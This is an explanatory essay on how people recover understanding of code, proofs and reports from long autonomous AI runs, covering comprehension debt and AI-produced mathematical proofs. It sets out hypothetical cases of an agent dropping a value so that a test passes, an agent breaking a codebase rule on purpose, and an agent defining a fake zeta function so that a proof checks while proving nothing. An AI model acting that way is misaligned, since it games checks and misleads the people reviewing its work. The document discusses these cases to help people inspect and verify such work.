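# Recovering human understanding of work done in long autonomous AI research runs

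## What people need to recover after an autonomous run

In an autonomous run, an AI agent plans and carries out work for hours or longer without a person following each step. The agent is usually a large language model with tools that let it edit files, run commands, start experiments and look at the results before it chooses what to do next. Anything it leaves behind, such as code, a proof, a dataset, a plot or a report, is an artifact. Software companies, mathematicians and AI laboratories now commission such runs, and they often rely on artifacts that no person has read in full. Understanding the work afterwards means finding out what the agent made, why it works, and whether anyone can safely depend on it.

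Suppose a researcher asks an agent one evening to find out why a small language model stops improving halfway through training, and to fix the problem. By morning the agent has changed 31 files, completed 46 training experiments and written a nine-page report that traces the fault to the order of the training data. The new training script works. The execution log, which is the full record, in order, of what the agent did and wrote, has several thousand entries. The researcher watched none of this. The report covers 37 of the 46 experiments, and the researcher cannot tell why the agent left out the other nine. One of the changed files belongs to a library that other projects share, and that change may be essential to the fix or left over from a failed attempt.

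Runs can last this long because another program often supervises the agent. The programmer Armin Ronacher describes this arrangement in *The Coming Loop* (2026). A task goes into a queue, an agent attempts it and stops, and a surrounding program called a harness decides whether the task is finished. If not, the harness sends the agent back to work or hands the task to another machine. Ronacher finds this works very well for translating code between languages, for speed experiments and for security scanning. He has had little success with it for code he cares about, partly because he wants to be able to explain his own systems without asking an AI first.

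In September 2026, Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the codebase of Anthropic, the company that develops it, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a report on Anthropic's amended stock-market filing. The share for research is lower: Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, according to Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) defines leading a task as completing most of it from a high-level instruction while a person only supervises. In February the share was below 1%. No task that Anthropic measured had reached full autonomy. Claude itself rated the tasks, so the 26% is best taken as a rough estimate.

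People cannot read all of this output, so someone has to decide what is worth recovering. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

### Three questions about one small program

The researcher with the new training script wants to know what it does, why it works, and whether it is safe to rely on or change. When a colleague wrote the code, one conversation would usually cover all of this, so it is easy to treat it as a single question. Even a very small program shows the difference. Imagine that an agent has written this function to average a day's readings from a greenhouse thermometer:

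```
def average(readings):
    kept = [r for r in readings if r != 85.0]
    return sum(kept) / len(kept)
```

A test supplies the readings 20, 22, 85 and 24 and checks that the result is 22. The test passes. The function drops any reading of exactly 85 and averages the rest, so we know what it does, at least for inputs like this one. (If every reading is 85, nothing remains to average and the program crashes. This test would not reveal that.)

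The code and the test don't show why the agent dropped 85. It may have known that some digital thermometers report 85 degrees just after power-up, before they take a first measurement. Or it may have found one wild value in its sample data, got an average of 37.75 where the test expected 22, and removed the value that caused the mismatch.

The answer matters once someone wants to use the function for anything else. If 85 is a power-up signal, the line has to stay as long as the greenhouse uses that sensor, and someone has to revisit it when a different model replaces the sensor. If the line was added only to fix one day's bad readings, the next wild value will still end up in the average. Anyone who copies the function to monitor a boiler, where 85 degrees is an ordinary temperature, will lose real measurements without warning.

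### Naur's argument about theories

Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that a program's text and documentation cannot fully convey this kind of knowledge. He held that the main product of programming is a theory in the programmers' heads, and that the code and its documentation are secondary. He took the word "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In this sense, a person has a theory of an activity if they can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program can relate each part of it to something in the world, explain why each part is the way it is, and see how best to fit in a new demand. If Naur is right, whoever wrote the thermometer function knows what 85 stands for and also what to do when the greenhouse buys new sensors.

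Naur's main evidence is a story about a compiler. Group A had written a good one, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. Group B had the full annotated code and extensive written design discussion, and could ask group A for advice. In several major cases, group B proposed additions that ignored facilities the compiler already had, although the documentation discussed those facilities at length. The additions would have destroyed the design's simplicity. Members of group A saw the problem at once and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the new compiler without group A's help. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

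Naur thought better documents could not have prevented this. To modify a program well, a programmer has to see that a new demand resembles something the program already handles, and he believed that rules can't capture this kind of resemblance, just as they can't capture the likeness between two faces or two tunes. He concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. It may keep running and producing useful results, and people notice its death only when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. Naur called reviving a program from its documentation alone "strictly impossible" and advised new teams to discard the old text and solve the problem afresh.

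Naur's evidence for this conclusion is thin. He relied on the compiler and one other case, a 200,000-line system for monitoring factories, whose fault-finders worked almost entirely from their own knowledge of the system and the annotated code. Neither case was an experiment. The decay of the compiler shows that later programmers lost the design, but not that they couldn't have recovered it with enough effort. Naur also gives a milder version of the conclusion, in which reviving a program takes a lot of work and may produce a theory that differs from the original and fits the code badly. This version is easier to accept, and it still describes a serious problem for someone who has to work with a finished run.

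### When the maker was an AI

A language model works from its context, the text it can take into account at one time, which includes its instructions, the files it has opened and its own notes. When the run ends, that context is usually gone, and a new session starts without it. In Naur's terms, the team has broken up before anyone reads the work. Naur tied theories to human beings, so he might have denied that an agent had one to lose, but the researcher's position is the same either way. Group B could ask group A, whereas the researcher can ask only a new session of the same model. That session may answer quickly and helpfully, but it has only the artifacts and the log to go on, so its explanation is a reconstruction, as anyone else's would be.

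Human teams almost never record every command they run, every file they open and every idea they abandon, but an agent's log may survive in full. *Beyond the 'Diff'* (2026) gives an invented example of how such a log can help. A web application has a rule that all database requests must pass through one dedicated layer of code. A user asks an agent to speed up the product catalogue by adding a cache, a store of recent answers. The agent adds one, but fills it by querying the database directly from another part of the program. The code passes its tests and the catalogue is faster. A reviewer reading the diff, the list of changed lines, sees a new import and a query, neither of which looks alarming. In the log, however, the agent had written that it would query the database directly "for lower latency" (a shorter delay), so the reviewer can tell that it broke the rule on purpose, and why.

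The same could happen with the thermometer. The log may show the agent opening the sensor's manual, or a test failing with 37.75, and either entry would settle the question in a minute. But that works only if the agent wrote down its reason, the written reason matches what it actually did, and a person finds the entry among thousands of others.

### Comprehension debt

When nobody does this work, a team builds up what programmers call comprehension debt. This is the gap between the amount of code an organisation runs and the amount any of its people understand. *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (Ahmad, 2026) credits the term to the software development expert Jason Gorman, who used it in a blog post of 30 September 2025. The engineer Addy Osmani helped popularise it with his essay *Comprehension Debt* in March 2026, and Stack Overflow's chief technology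 officer has since used it in TechRadar's *The rise of “comprehension debt” in the age of AI coding*.

Comprehension debt extends an older metaphor, technical debt, which Ward Cunningham introduced in 1992 to describe the extra work that shortcuts in code cause later. Ahmad lists three differences. Comprehension debt is in people's heads rather than in the code. Engineers can't find it by inspecting the code, as they can with technical debt, and it goes unnoticed until somebody needs to understand something and can't. Finally, technical debt comes from shortcuts in design, but comprehension debt grows whenever code grows faster than understanding, even if the code is excellent and every test passes.

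Many writers prefer the term "cognitive debt" for much the same thing, especially when discussing a team's shared understanding. The computer scientist Margaret-Anne Storey, who draws directly on Naur, describes a case from her teaching in a blog post on cognitive debt (2026). By the seventh or eighth week of a course, one student team could no longer make simple changes without breaking something. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey questioned them, none could explain why the team had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit together.

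Sources disagree about whether teams notice the debt as they take it on. Osmani thinks it usually accumulates without anyone deciding to let it, through hundreds of reviews in which the code looked fine. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026), a review of 76 blog posts, articles and other practitioner sources, also finds that it can build up unnoticed behind working code. But developers in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) knowingly postponed understanding the code because it worked, and at least one of them dealt with later bugs by giving those to an AI too and rerunning the tests. That keeps a system running but makes the team more dependent on the AI.

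The number of unread lines is a poor measure of the problem. Tavantzis and colleagues measure debt as the gap between what people understand and what present or future work requires them to understand, so by their definition much unread code creates no debt. The programmer Simon Willison, in posts on cognitive debt (2026), gives the example of code that fetches data from a database and prints it in a standard format. He can try it, guess how it works and glance over it to be sure. But in more ambitious projects, he got lost after adding whole features without reviewing them, and could no longer decide confidently what to build next. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) adds that heavy use of AI can go with low debt, while one opaque component can create a lot of debt if it is critical.

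### Checking against a specification

Some people doubt that anyone needs to recover the reasons. Haldar, in *Cognitive Debt and the Future of Programming*, points out that nobody has ever understood everything in a computer system, and that programmers do not inspect the machine instructions their compilers produce. He accepts that agents still make mistakes and that most of their code needs supervision, but he thinks that for some kinds of application people can already keep the specification, treat the code as disposable and regenerate it when needed. A specification states precisely what a program or proof should achieve, and verification establishes that an artifact meets its specification, whether or not anyone knows why it does.

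Tests are the everyday form of verification, and they cover only the inputs that somebody thought to try. A proof can cover every input. To make sure that a proof contains no errors, people can write it in a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical reasoning step by step. Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, is the one that matters most in the cases that follow. A very short Lean proof looks like this:

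```
theorem add_nothing (n : Nat) : n + 0 = n := rfl
```

Everything before the sign `:=` is the statement, here that any natural number plus zero equals itself. Everything after it is the proof, here the single word `rfl`, which means that the two sides are equal by definition. A proof could also be a million lines long. The kernel, a small program at the core of Lean, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic and Lean's basic assumptions, regardless of whether a mathematician or an AI found the steps. A person can therefore have good reason to believe a theorem without reading its proof, which matters most when the proof is too long for anyone to read.

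But the kernel cannot check whether the statement expresses what its author meant. Someone who wants a program to sort lists might write the specification "the output is in ascending order". A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, and Lean would accept a proof that it does. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Definitions carry a similar risk. If an agent defines "prime number" to include 1, its theorems about primes may be correct but concern the wrong numbers. Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics written in Lean, reduces this risk because people have reviewed its definitions and many others have used them.

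An agent could also use Lean to prove that the thermometer function returns the average of the readings that are not 85, for every list that contains at least one such reading. The greenhouse owner would then know what the function does with those lists, but not why it leaves out 85.

Osmani objects more broadly to relying on specifications. Turning one into a working program takes many small decisions about errors, speed and unusual cases, and no specification covers them all. One that did would be more or less the program itself in another notation. He is writing about specifications in ordinary language, which people also have to trust the AI to follow. A formal proof removes the need for that trust, but it doesn't cover behaviour that the specification leaves open. Someone still has to find out what the agent chose there and whether it chose well.

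## AI proofs that experts have explained: the quasi-Riemann hypothesis and others

Checking a theorem's proof resolves more than checking most software does, because a theorem has no behaviour beyond its statement. But the check does not explain why the theorem is true or give mathematicians ideas they could use on other problems. Mathematicians have begun to use the word "digestion" for the work of getting that understanding from a proof, in which specialists explain the result, connect it to what they know and learn to use its ideas.

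On 6 October 2026, OpenAI announced 377 mathematical results from a model it had not released. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) singled out one of them because experts had managed to explain it, unlike other recent AI proofs.

### What the theorem states

The Riemann zeta function begins as an infinite sum,

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots$$

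which mathematicians extend to complex numbers *s* where the sum itself has no finite value. The points where the function equals zero determine how regularly the prime numbers occur. The zeros that matter all lie in a vertical strip of the complex plane, where the real part of *s* is between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, puts every one of them on the strip's centre line, at 1/2. It was still open when OpenAI announced its results, and AI proved it the following month.

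The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is much weaker than the Riemann hypothesis. *Averages of Artin characters and their relation to the Davenport–Heilbronn theorem* (2026) defines it as the claim that some fixed margin at the right-hand edge of the strip contains no zeros. OpenAI's model proved this with a margin of 1/8, so no zero has a real part above 7/8. Because the zeros are symmetric about the centre line, an equal margin on the left is also empty, and together the two margins make up a quarter of the strip. Previously, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a sliver that gets narrower further up the strip (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026).

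The theorem says that the number of primes below *x* differs from the standard prediction by at most roughly $x^{7/8}$. About $5 \times 10^{77}$ primes lie below $10^{80}$. Leaving smaller factors aside, the new theorem limits the error in the prediction to $10^{70}$, and the full hypothesis would limit it to about $10^{40}$. The weaker limit is enough for many applications, which need only an error of at most *x* raised to some fixed power less than 1. Maksym Radziwiłł, a number theorist at New York University, told Quanta Magazine that most consequences of the Riemann hypothesis already follow from the weaker version. The theorem also covers the Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 7, 17, 27, 37.

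Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers University, said in The New York Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) that a human author would have earned "an instant Fields Medal".

### What OpenAI released

Leech and colleagues counted 722 papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that OpenAI had given the model. Most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* states that the average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this cost between $100 and $1,000 per result. The quasi-Riemann proof did not come from this standard procedure. OpenAI gave no figure for it, but Leech and colleagues suspect that it cost much more.

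Only ten results came with the prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning. For nearly all the others, readers had a finished paper and sometimes a Lean file, but no record of what the model had tried.

The quasi-Riemann proof came with more help than most. The main paper is 199 pages long. According to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of the release, OpenAI also supplied a companion paper that people had edited, which proves a weaker bound of 11/12. There was a Lean proof as well. Its statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's existing definition of the zeta function, so Leech and colleagues saw little room for a statement that only appeared to match. A simplified version of the central claim would fit on two lines:

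```
theorem no_zeros (s : ℂ) (h : 7/8 < s.re) (h1 : s ≠ 1) :
    riemannZeta s ≠ 0
```

The quasi-Riemann hypothesis here is that zeta of *s* is not zero if the real part of *s* is above 7/8 and *s* is not 1. A number theorist can read this statement in seconds, but few specifications are so easy to inspect. Four days later, Leech and colleagues noted that, for the release as a whole, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

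### How number theorists worked through the proof

Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology were among the people who analyzed the proof, which used some techniques the two had developed for a different problem. Dunn said in Georgia Tech's *Dunn’s Research Contributes to OpenAI’s Proof of the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* that seeing them there "was unexpected".

One standard way to show that the zeta function has no zeros in some region is to study its reciprocal, which is also an infinite sum:

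$$\frac{1}{\zeta(s)} = 1 - \frac{1}{2^s} - \frac{1}{3^s} - \frac{1}{5^s} + \frac{1}{6^s} - \frac{1}{7^s} + \cdots$$

The Möbius function gives a number a plus sign if it is a product of an even number of different primes and a minus sign if it is a product of an odd number of them. Numbers that any prime divides twice drop out of the sum. If the pluses and minuses cancel well enough for the sum to stay finite wherever the real part of *s* is above 7/8, then the zeta function can't be zero there, because the sum equals one divided by the zeta function. The hard part is proving that so much cancellation occurs.

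The model's proof establishes the cancellation indirectly. According to *What the Machine Invented*, a known identity absorbs the Möbius signs into cubic Gauss sums, which are finite sums of complex numbers long studied in number theory. These sums are also the coefficients of a highly symmetric function, the Kubota–Patterson theta function, and the proof uses its symmetry to control them. It draws on expansions of that function by Dunn and Radziwiłł, work by Roger Heath-Brown, and a prime-counting theorem by Jesse Thorner and Asif Zaman. The survey searched for earlier uses of this kind of symmetry to bound Möbius sums and found none. Dunn called the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

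This made the proof much easier to digest. In Naur's terms, the readers already had the theory of several components and had to work out how the model had connected them. Even so, this took time, and thirteen days after the release Quanta Magazine reported that the number theorists were "starting to get answers". On 23 October, in the article from Georgia Tech, Dunn said he believed the 11/12 manuscript was correct. He and others were still trying to understand why its arguments work and how far the method can go. His endorsement is for the edited companion, which proves less than the 199-page paper. Starting with a weaker version of a result may help people understand it.

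### Using the theorem and changing the proof

Mathematicians can use a theorem without knowing why it is true, and several did so within weeks. *A conditional bound $\Lambda\le0.13963$ for the de Bruijn–Newman constant* (2026) improves an estimate for a number closely tied to the Riemann hypothesis. It uses the OpenAI theorem only once, to get a starting value of 9/16, and the paper states that nobody examined the theorem's proof or formalization for this purpose. *Averages of Artin characters and their relation to the Davenport–Heilbronn theorem* replaces an older theorem in one of its arguments with the quasi-Riemann hypothesis and gets a stronger result.

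Improving the bound itself requires working through the details of the proof. This resembles a request to change a program, which Naur thought would expose a dead one. *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) obtained a better bound within a week of the release. It uses the theorem that no zeros lie beyond 7/8 in the original argument, which allows a better choice of one parameter and gives a wider margin. OpenAI's Codex, an AI system, helped draft the paper and search for better bounds. Dylan Cureton and Thorner, whose earlier work was one of the proof's ingredients, used a system called AxiomProver to extend the theorem to the zeta functions of all number fields.

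In November, *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using $\mathbb Q[i]$* (2026) gave a shorter, different proof that uses the complex numbers whose real and imaginary parts are rational. Its bound of 599/600 is far weaker than 7/8. According to the paper, the author provided the idea, the model GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the first proof, and the author then improved it.

These papers show that people could use the proof's ideas very soon. It is harder to judge how much the people themselves understood, because AI did a substantial part of the work in all three.

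### Results that readers found hard to follow

On 8 September, four weeks before the October release, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which carries a million-dollar prize. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is whether a smooth flow can ever develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down. The proof shows that it can. According to Kakaes in *Transformation*, Quanta's weekly column on mathematics and AI, about 10,000 autonomous agents found the proof.

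Two weeks later, mathematicians believed the proof but had learned little from it. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), James Maynard of the University of Oxford said that extracting any human understanding from the 166-page manuscript had been very difficult. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said the manuscript was "not written for humans".

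After about the same amount of time, experts had begun to understand the quasi-Riemann proof but not the Navier–Stokes proof. Fame can't explain the difference, since both problems were famous. The quasi-Riemann proof's use of earlier human work doesn't fully explain it either, because Kakaes also describes a long research program behind the Navier–Stokes result. The edited companion paper may have helped, and so may the small number of ideas that readers of the quasi-Riemann proof had to combine. Two cases are too few to show how much each of these contributed.

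Even an expert whose own work the model used may still need time to understand its proof. The computer scientist Henry Yuen proved a partial result on a problem in quantum computing in 2016, and OpenAI's model later proved the stronger version. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen writes that he is gratified that the proof starts where his paper stopped. But he expects to need time to digest it, and he found the reasoning document that OpenAI supplied "interesting but opaque".

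Reactions to the rest of the October release were similar. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected signed responses from mathematicians in the first days. Roman Sauer recognised a favourite technique of his in the solutions to two very different problems. Henry Wilton, who cared about at least a dozen of the problems, found that the write-ups "vary wildly in quality" and expected that checking and digesting them would take months. He also objected that OpenAI had named no authors and had not submitted the papers to journals, one of the places where mathematicians normally digest new work. *Primes between 8th powers?* (2026) more harshly calls most of the 722 papers unreadable and says a journal would reject them without review. By mid-October OpenAI had withdrawn three papers and corrected at least twelve. The company has promised better exposition and citations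 in future releases, and money for workshops on understanding major AI results.

### The Jacobian counterexample

The difference between checking a result and understanding it is clearest when the result is a single example. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Harvard and Anthropic, announced that Anthropic's model Fable had found a counterexample to the almost 90-year-old Jacobian conjecture, as reported in The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*.

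The conjecture was that a polynomial map from a complex space to itself can be undone as a whole if its Jacobian determinant, a quantity computed from the map's derivatives, is nonzero at every point. This condition ensures, by a standard result in calculus, that the map can be undone close to any given point. For example, the map that sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*) has Jacobian determinant 1 everywhere, and we can recover the input from an output (*u*, *v*) by setting *y* = *v* and *x* = *u* − *v*².

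Refuting it requires a map that passes the test everywhere but sends two different points to the same output, so the output doesn't determine which point it came from. Lean is hardly necessary to check such a map. Given the map and the two points, anyone with patience can differentiate, multiply out the determinant, see that everything but a nonzero constant cancels, and substitute the points. But as with the greenhouse function that drops readings of 85, establishing what the formula does doesn't explain its origin. The calculation gives no hint of why these particular polynomials work when decades of attempts had failed, or how anyone might have thought of them.

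Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, took up that second question in a blog post that he presented as a digestion of the counterexample. The post explains a formula that others could already verify. Weinreich (2026) argues for total opposition to AI in mathematics in the essay *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, and points out that, by Tao's own disclosure, the post includes thoughts he obtained from an AI while writing it. Weinreich compares this to the well-known trick where a novice plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. The novice is sure to win one game or draw both without understanding either.

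The comparison is only partly fair. A novice who relays moves cannot answer a question about them, but a mathematician can test an AI's explanation, reject parts of it and defend the rest. If Tao can do that, the explanation is his as well, even if it came from an AI. Weinreich's stronger argument is that writing up a proof is a necessary step in understanding it, and that close reading is no substitute. If so, mathematicians who let AI do both the proving and the explaining will understand less even if every explanation is correct. He also notes that tens of follow-up papers on the counterexample appeared within a week, many with heavy use of AI, so a rush of papers about a result is weak evidence that people have understood it.

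### Anthropic's result on the zeros of the zeta function

Anthropic published a much fuller record with its result of August 2026. *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed to prove the hypothesis, but it did prove that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the centre line. Mathematicians had previously shown this for at least 41.6%. TechSpot reported that Maynard saw no path from such results to the full hypothesis, because even a very high percentage leaves room for exceptions.

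The run took two sessions and 31 million output tokens (word fragments). Claude first tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself. The copies ran 2,400 commands, wrote hundreds of short programs and tested claims against known zeros. Sumner contributed little beyond encouragement. Claude then had copies look for counterexamples, prove the result again from scratch and search 54 papers for signs that somebody had already found it. It wrote a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it.

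Two Anthropic mathematicians, Alpöge and Ralph Furman, studied the paper, validated it and worked out how it related to earlier research. They condensed the proof into a short note for experts. Two outside specialists, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, examined the paper on short notice. Here too, one of the readers had helped to develop the proof's methods, since Goldston co-authored some of the work it relies on. Another Anthropic employee worked with Claude on a Lean version. Three days after the announcement, Anthropic posted a revised paper, in which Claude had made the proof clearer and added historical context. Anthropic does not say how many hours any of these people spent.

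What they recovered was quite compact. Claude had combined three lines of existing work by means of an inequality about quadratic forms, which can be thought of as symmetric tables of numbers. The simplest inequality of this type concerns a table's eigenvalues, numbers that measure how strongly it stretches space in certain directions. If *r* of them are not zero, then

$$r \ge \frac{(\text{sum of the eigenvalues})^2}{\text{sum of their squares}}$$

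The sum of the eigenvalues and the sum of their squares together give a minimum for how many eigenvalues are nonzero. If the sums are 10 and 20, for example, at least five are nonzero. In Claude's proof, zeros on the centre line correspond to positive directions and zeros off it to negative ones, and similar sums give a minimum for the share of zeros on the line. According to Anthropic's account, the step that made the difference was deciding to treat both kinds of zeros together.

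Besides the paper, the note and the Lean proof, Anthropic published Claude's own account of how it found the result and detailed transcripts of the process. Readers can look there for what Claude tried and gave up. They can do this for almost none of the results in OpenAI's October release.

### Tao's five stages

By August, Tao had turned experiences like these into a general argument. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Tao (2026) assumes that AI will soon do a reasonable share of research mathematics and asks what mathematicians want from a solved problem. For a long time they could aim to solve as many problems as possible, because new techniques, trained students and better textbooks tended to follow. Those benefits may no longer follow once AI pursues that goal very hard. Tao therefore divides problem solving into five stages and expects work to pile up wherever one stage is faster than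 the next.

| Stage | What has to happen | Why work piles up |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | A person or an AI finds a proof | AI speeds this stage up most visibly |
| Verification | Somebody establishes that the proof is correct | New proofs arrive faster than anyone checks them |
| Exposition | Somebody writes an account that others can follow | Correct proofs arrive faster than readable write-ups |
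| Acceptance | Referees and other specialists digest the result and use it in their own work | Experts referee as volunteers, and there are only so many of them |
| Canonicalization | The field finds the best proof and the natural level of generality, and puts the result in its textbooks | This needs broad agreement, which is slow to form |

Verification has gone better than Tao expected. A November instalment of Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that a swarm of Anthropic's agents formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days in September, and that by November the company could do this in 30 hours. About a third of OpenAI's October results came with formal proofs (Leech and colleagues put it at 42%). Somebody still has to check the rest in another way, and people must also confirm that each formal statement is the right one. But proof checking is no longer the obvious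 bottleneck for major results.

The delay now comes in explaining proofs and getting them accepted. In August, Alpöge used Claude to show that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, which had been an open question since 1947. The geometer Mohammed Abouzaid told Kakaes that the nearly 100-page paper was "so poorly written that it will take a while to check". A researcher at OpenAI formally proved a version of the statement, and the mathematician Phillip Engel wrote a clearer account of the argument. Abouzaid thought that the formal proof had made people confident in the statement, but that the work of understanding Alpöge's argument had only just begun.

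Tao considers canonicalization the most valuable stage and the one AI can speed up least. The quasi-Riemann case partly contradicts him on the second point. Finding the natural generality of a theorem is part of this stage as he describes it, and AxiomProver helped extend the result to all number fields within days. GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the first draft of a proof by a simpler route. AI can evidently supply candidates for the textbook version, but mathematicians as a community still have to choose among them, and a few weeks is far too short to show how long that will take.

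### Lost friction

Tao also complains that AI prose can be too smooth. When people write up a proof, the hard parts tend to show. The author may apologize, state a lemma with unusual care, or include a paragraph that has clearly been rewritten many times. Tao calls this natural friction, and thinks readers learn from it where to slow down. As a young mathematician, he covered a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain with frustrated annotations. He came to understand how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers. An AI that polishes every step equally removes these signals along with the typos.

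None of the mathematicians quoted above complained that the AI papers were too easy. They found them dense, badly organised or unreadable, which better fits another of Tao's observations, that AI writing explains trivial steps at length but treats the new ones briefly or obscurely. Lost friction may become a problem as the prose improves, but these cases can't confirm it yet. Anthropic's transcripts could be a partial remedy because they preserve the false starts that a polished paper leaves out, though somebody would have to search them for the instructive ones.

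### What Tao recommends

Most of Tao's recommendations come from the Leiden Declaration, a June 2026 statement on AI and mathematics that the International Mathematical Union has endorsed. Authors should disclose the tools they used, make reviewing easier with precise references and formal proofs, keep credit and responsibility with people, and try to find the sources of an AI's ideas. Finding these sources has a practical benefit as well as an ethical one, because the people best placed to explain an AI proof have repeatedly been those whose methods it used, and accurate references are the quickest way to find them.

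Tao wants mathematicians to give less prestige to being first with a proof and more to explaining, refereeing and reworking it. Weinreich doubts that this will work, because checking so many AI papers sounds boring, and he expects companies to hand that job to machines too. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson has no doubt that if mathematicians understood the new ideas in all 372 papers, they could do all sorts of new things with them, some of practical value. He concedes that this is not a reason to keep people involved for anyone content to let AI understand and apply the ideas as well.

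Tao's rule of thumb is stricter than anything in the declaration as he quotes it. Under his rule, nobody should publish a result unless its authors can show that they could give a clear, correct and properly attributed expert talk on it. He regards a proof that no person can explain as incomplete, even if a computer has verified it. Anthropic came close to this standard with its zeta result, since two of its mathematicians had studied the proof before the announcement. OpenAI's quasi-Riemann paper had no named author who could have given such a talk. But outside experts could begin to understand the proof only because OpenAI had released it, so the rule makes more sense for journals than for a first public draft.

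Weinreich rejects the AI tools that Tao is willing to use, but he proposes a similar test. Any mathematician who demonstrates an author's level of understanding of a paper should, in his view, be able to claim co-ownership of it, even after publication. He acknowledges that explaining one paper in full to a sceptical audience often takes an entire graduate course.

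## The proof of the Riemann hypothesis: 17 million lines and the work of reading them

The quasi-Riemann proof had a companion paper that people had edited. Six weeks later, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis without a paper. Alpöge, who had announced the Jacobian counterexample in July, made the proof with Claude and released it as 175,187 Lean files. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) mentions only one other document, a four-page note on Alpöge's website.

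The files contain about 17 million lines of Lean code. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, writes that this is probably more than people have ever written by hand. The files prove that every zero of the zeta function inside the critical strip has real part 1/2, and that the same is true for all Dirichlet L-functions, which is called the generalized Riemann hypothesis.

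### What Alpöge did and did not understand

Alpöge had planned since he was a student to work on the Riemann hypothesis. In the note he describes a simpler "toy" problem in which two very different ideas worked together. He steered Claude towards a setting where the same combination might settle the real problem, and from there, he writes, Claude far outpaced him. The finished argument relies on automorphic forms on higher-rank groups, which are highly symmetric functions. Alpöge says he has little mastery of these, and acknowledges that he presented a complete argument before mastering a large area of the mathematics around it. He intends to learn that mathematics, speak about the proof and write it up properly.

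The note includes a timeline of the main ideas, starting on 6 October, which Claude compiled afterwards. Alpöge warns that where Claude was the expert, he is more or less paraphrasing an AI summary that might make no sense, and he refers readers to the Lean code. The timeline is therefore least reliable for the ideas he didn't understand well. He had also written a longer, messier account of the search, but a mathematician he trusted advised him to get to the point and supply a timeline. The longer account might have told readers more about why the proof takes the route it does. Anthropic had published detailed transcripts with its August result on the zeros, but this proof came without any.

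### Four checks within a day

On 21 November the people who maintain Lean and its library certified in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof was correct. They worked through four questions that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) eight days before the release. Buzzard wrote the questions for any collection of Lean code, especially AI-generated code.

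Alpöge asks whether the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the theorem, since a proof labeled with a famous name could be a proof of some other claim. Mathlib already had a definition of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted, so he could use that definition instead of writing his own.

He also asks whether the code compiles, because Lean reports an error if a step doesn't follow or a piece is missing. For very large proofs, the main obstacle is hardware. Buzzard didn't have enough memory to compile the 13 million lines of Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Dozens of people compiled the Riemann proof within a day. One of them, Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had finished by 16:43 UTC on the day of the release (Sutherland,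 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

Code can compile and still prove the wrong thing, so Buzzard's next question is whether it proves the statement that people have read. An agent could slip in a definition of its own, as in this invented example:

```
def zeta (s : ℂ) : ℂ := 1

theorem riemann (s : ℂ) (h : zeta s = 0) : s.re = 1 / 2 := by
  simp [zeta] at h
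```

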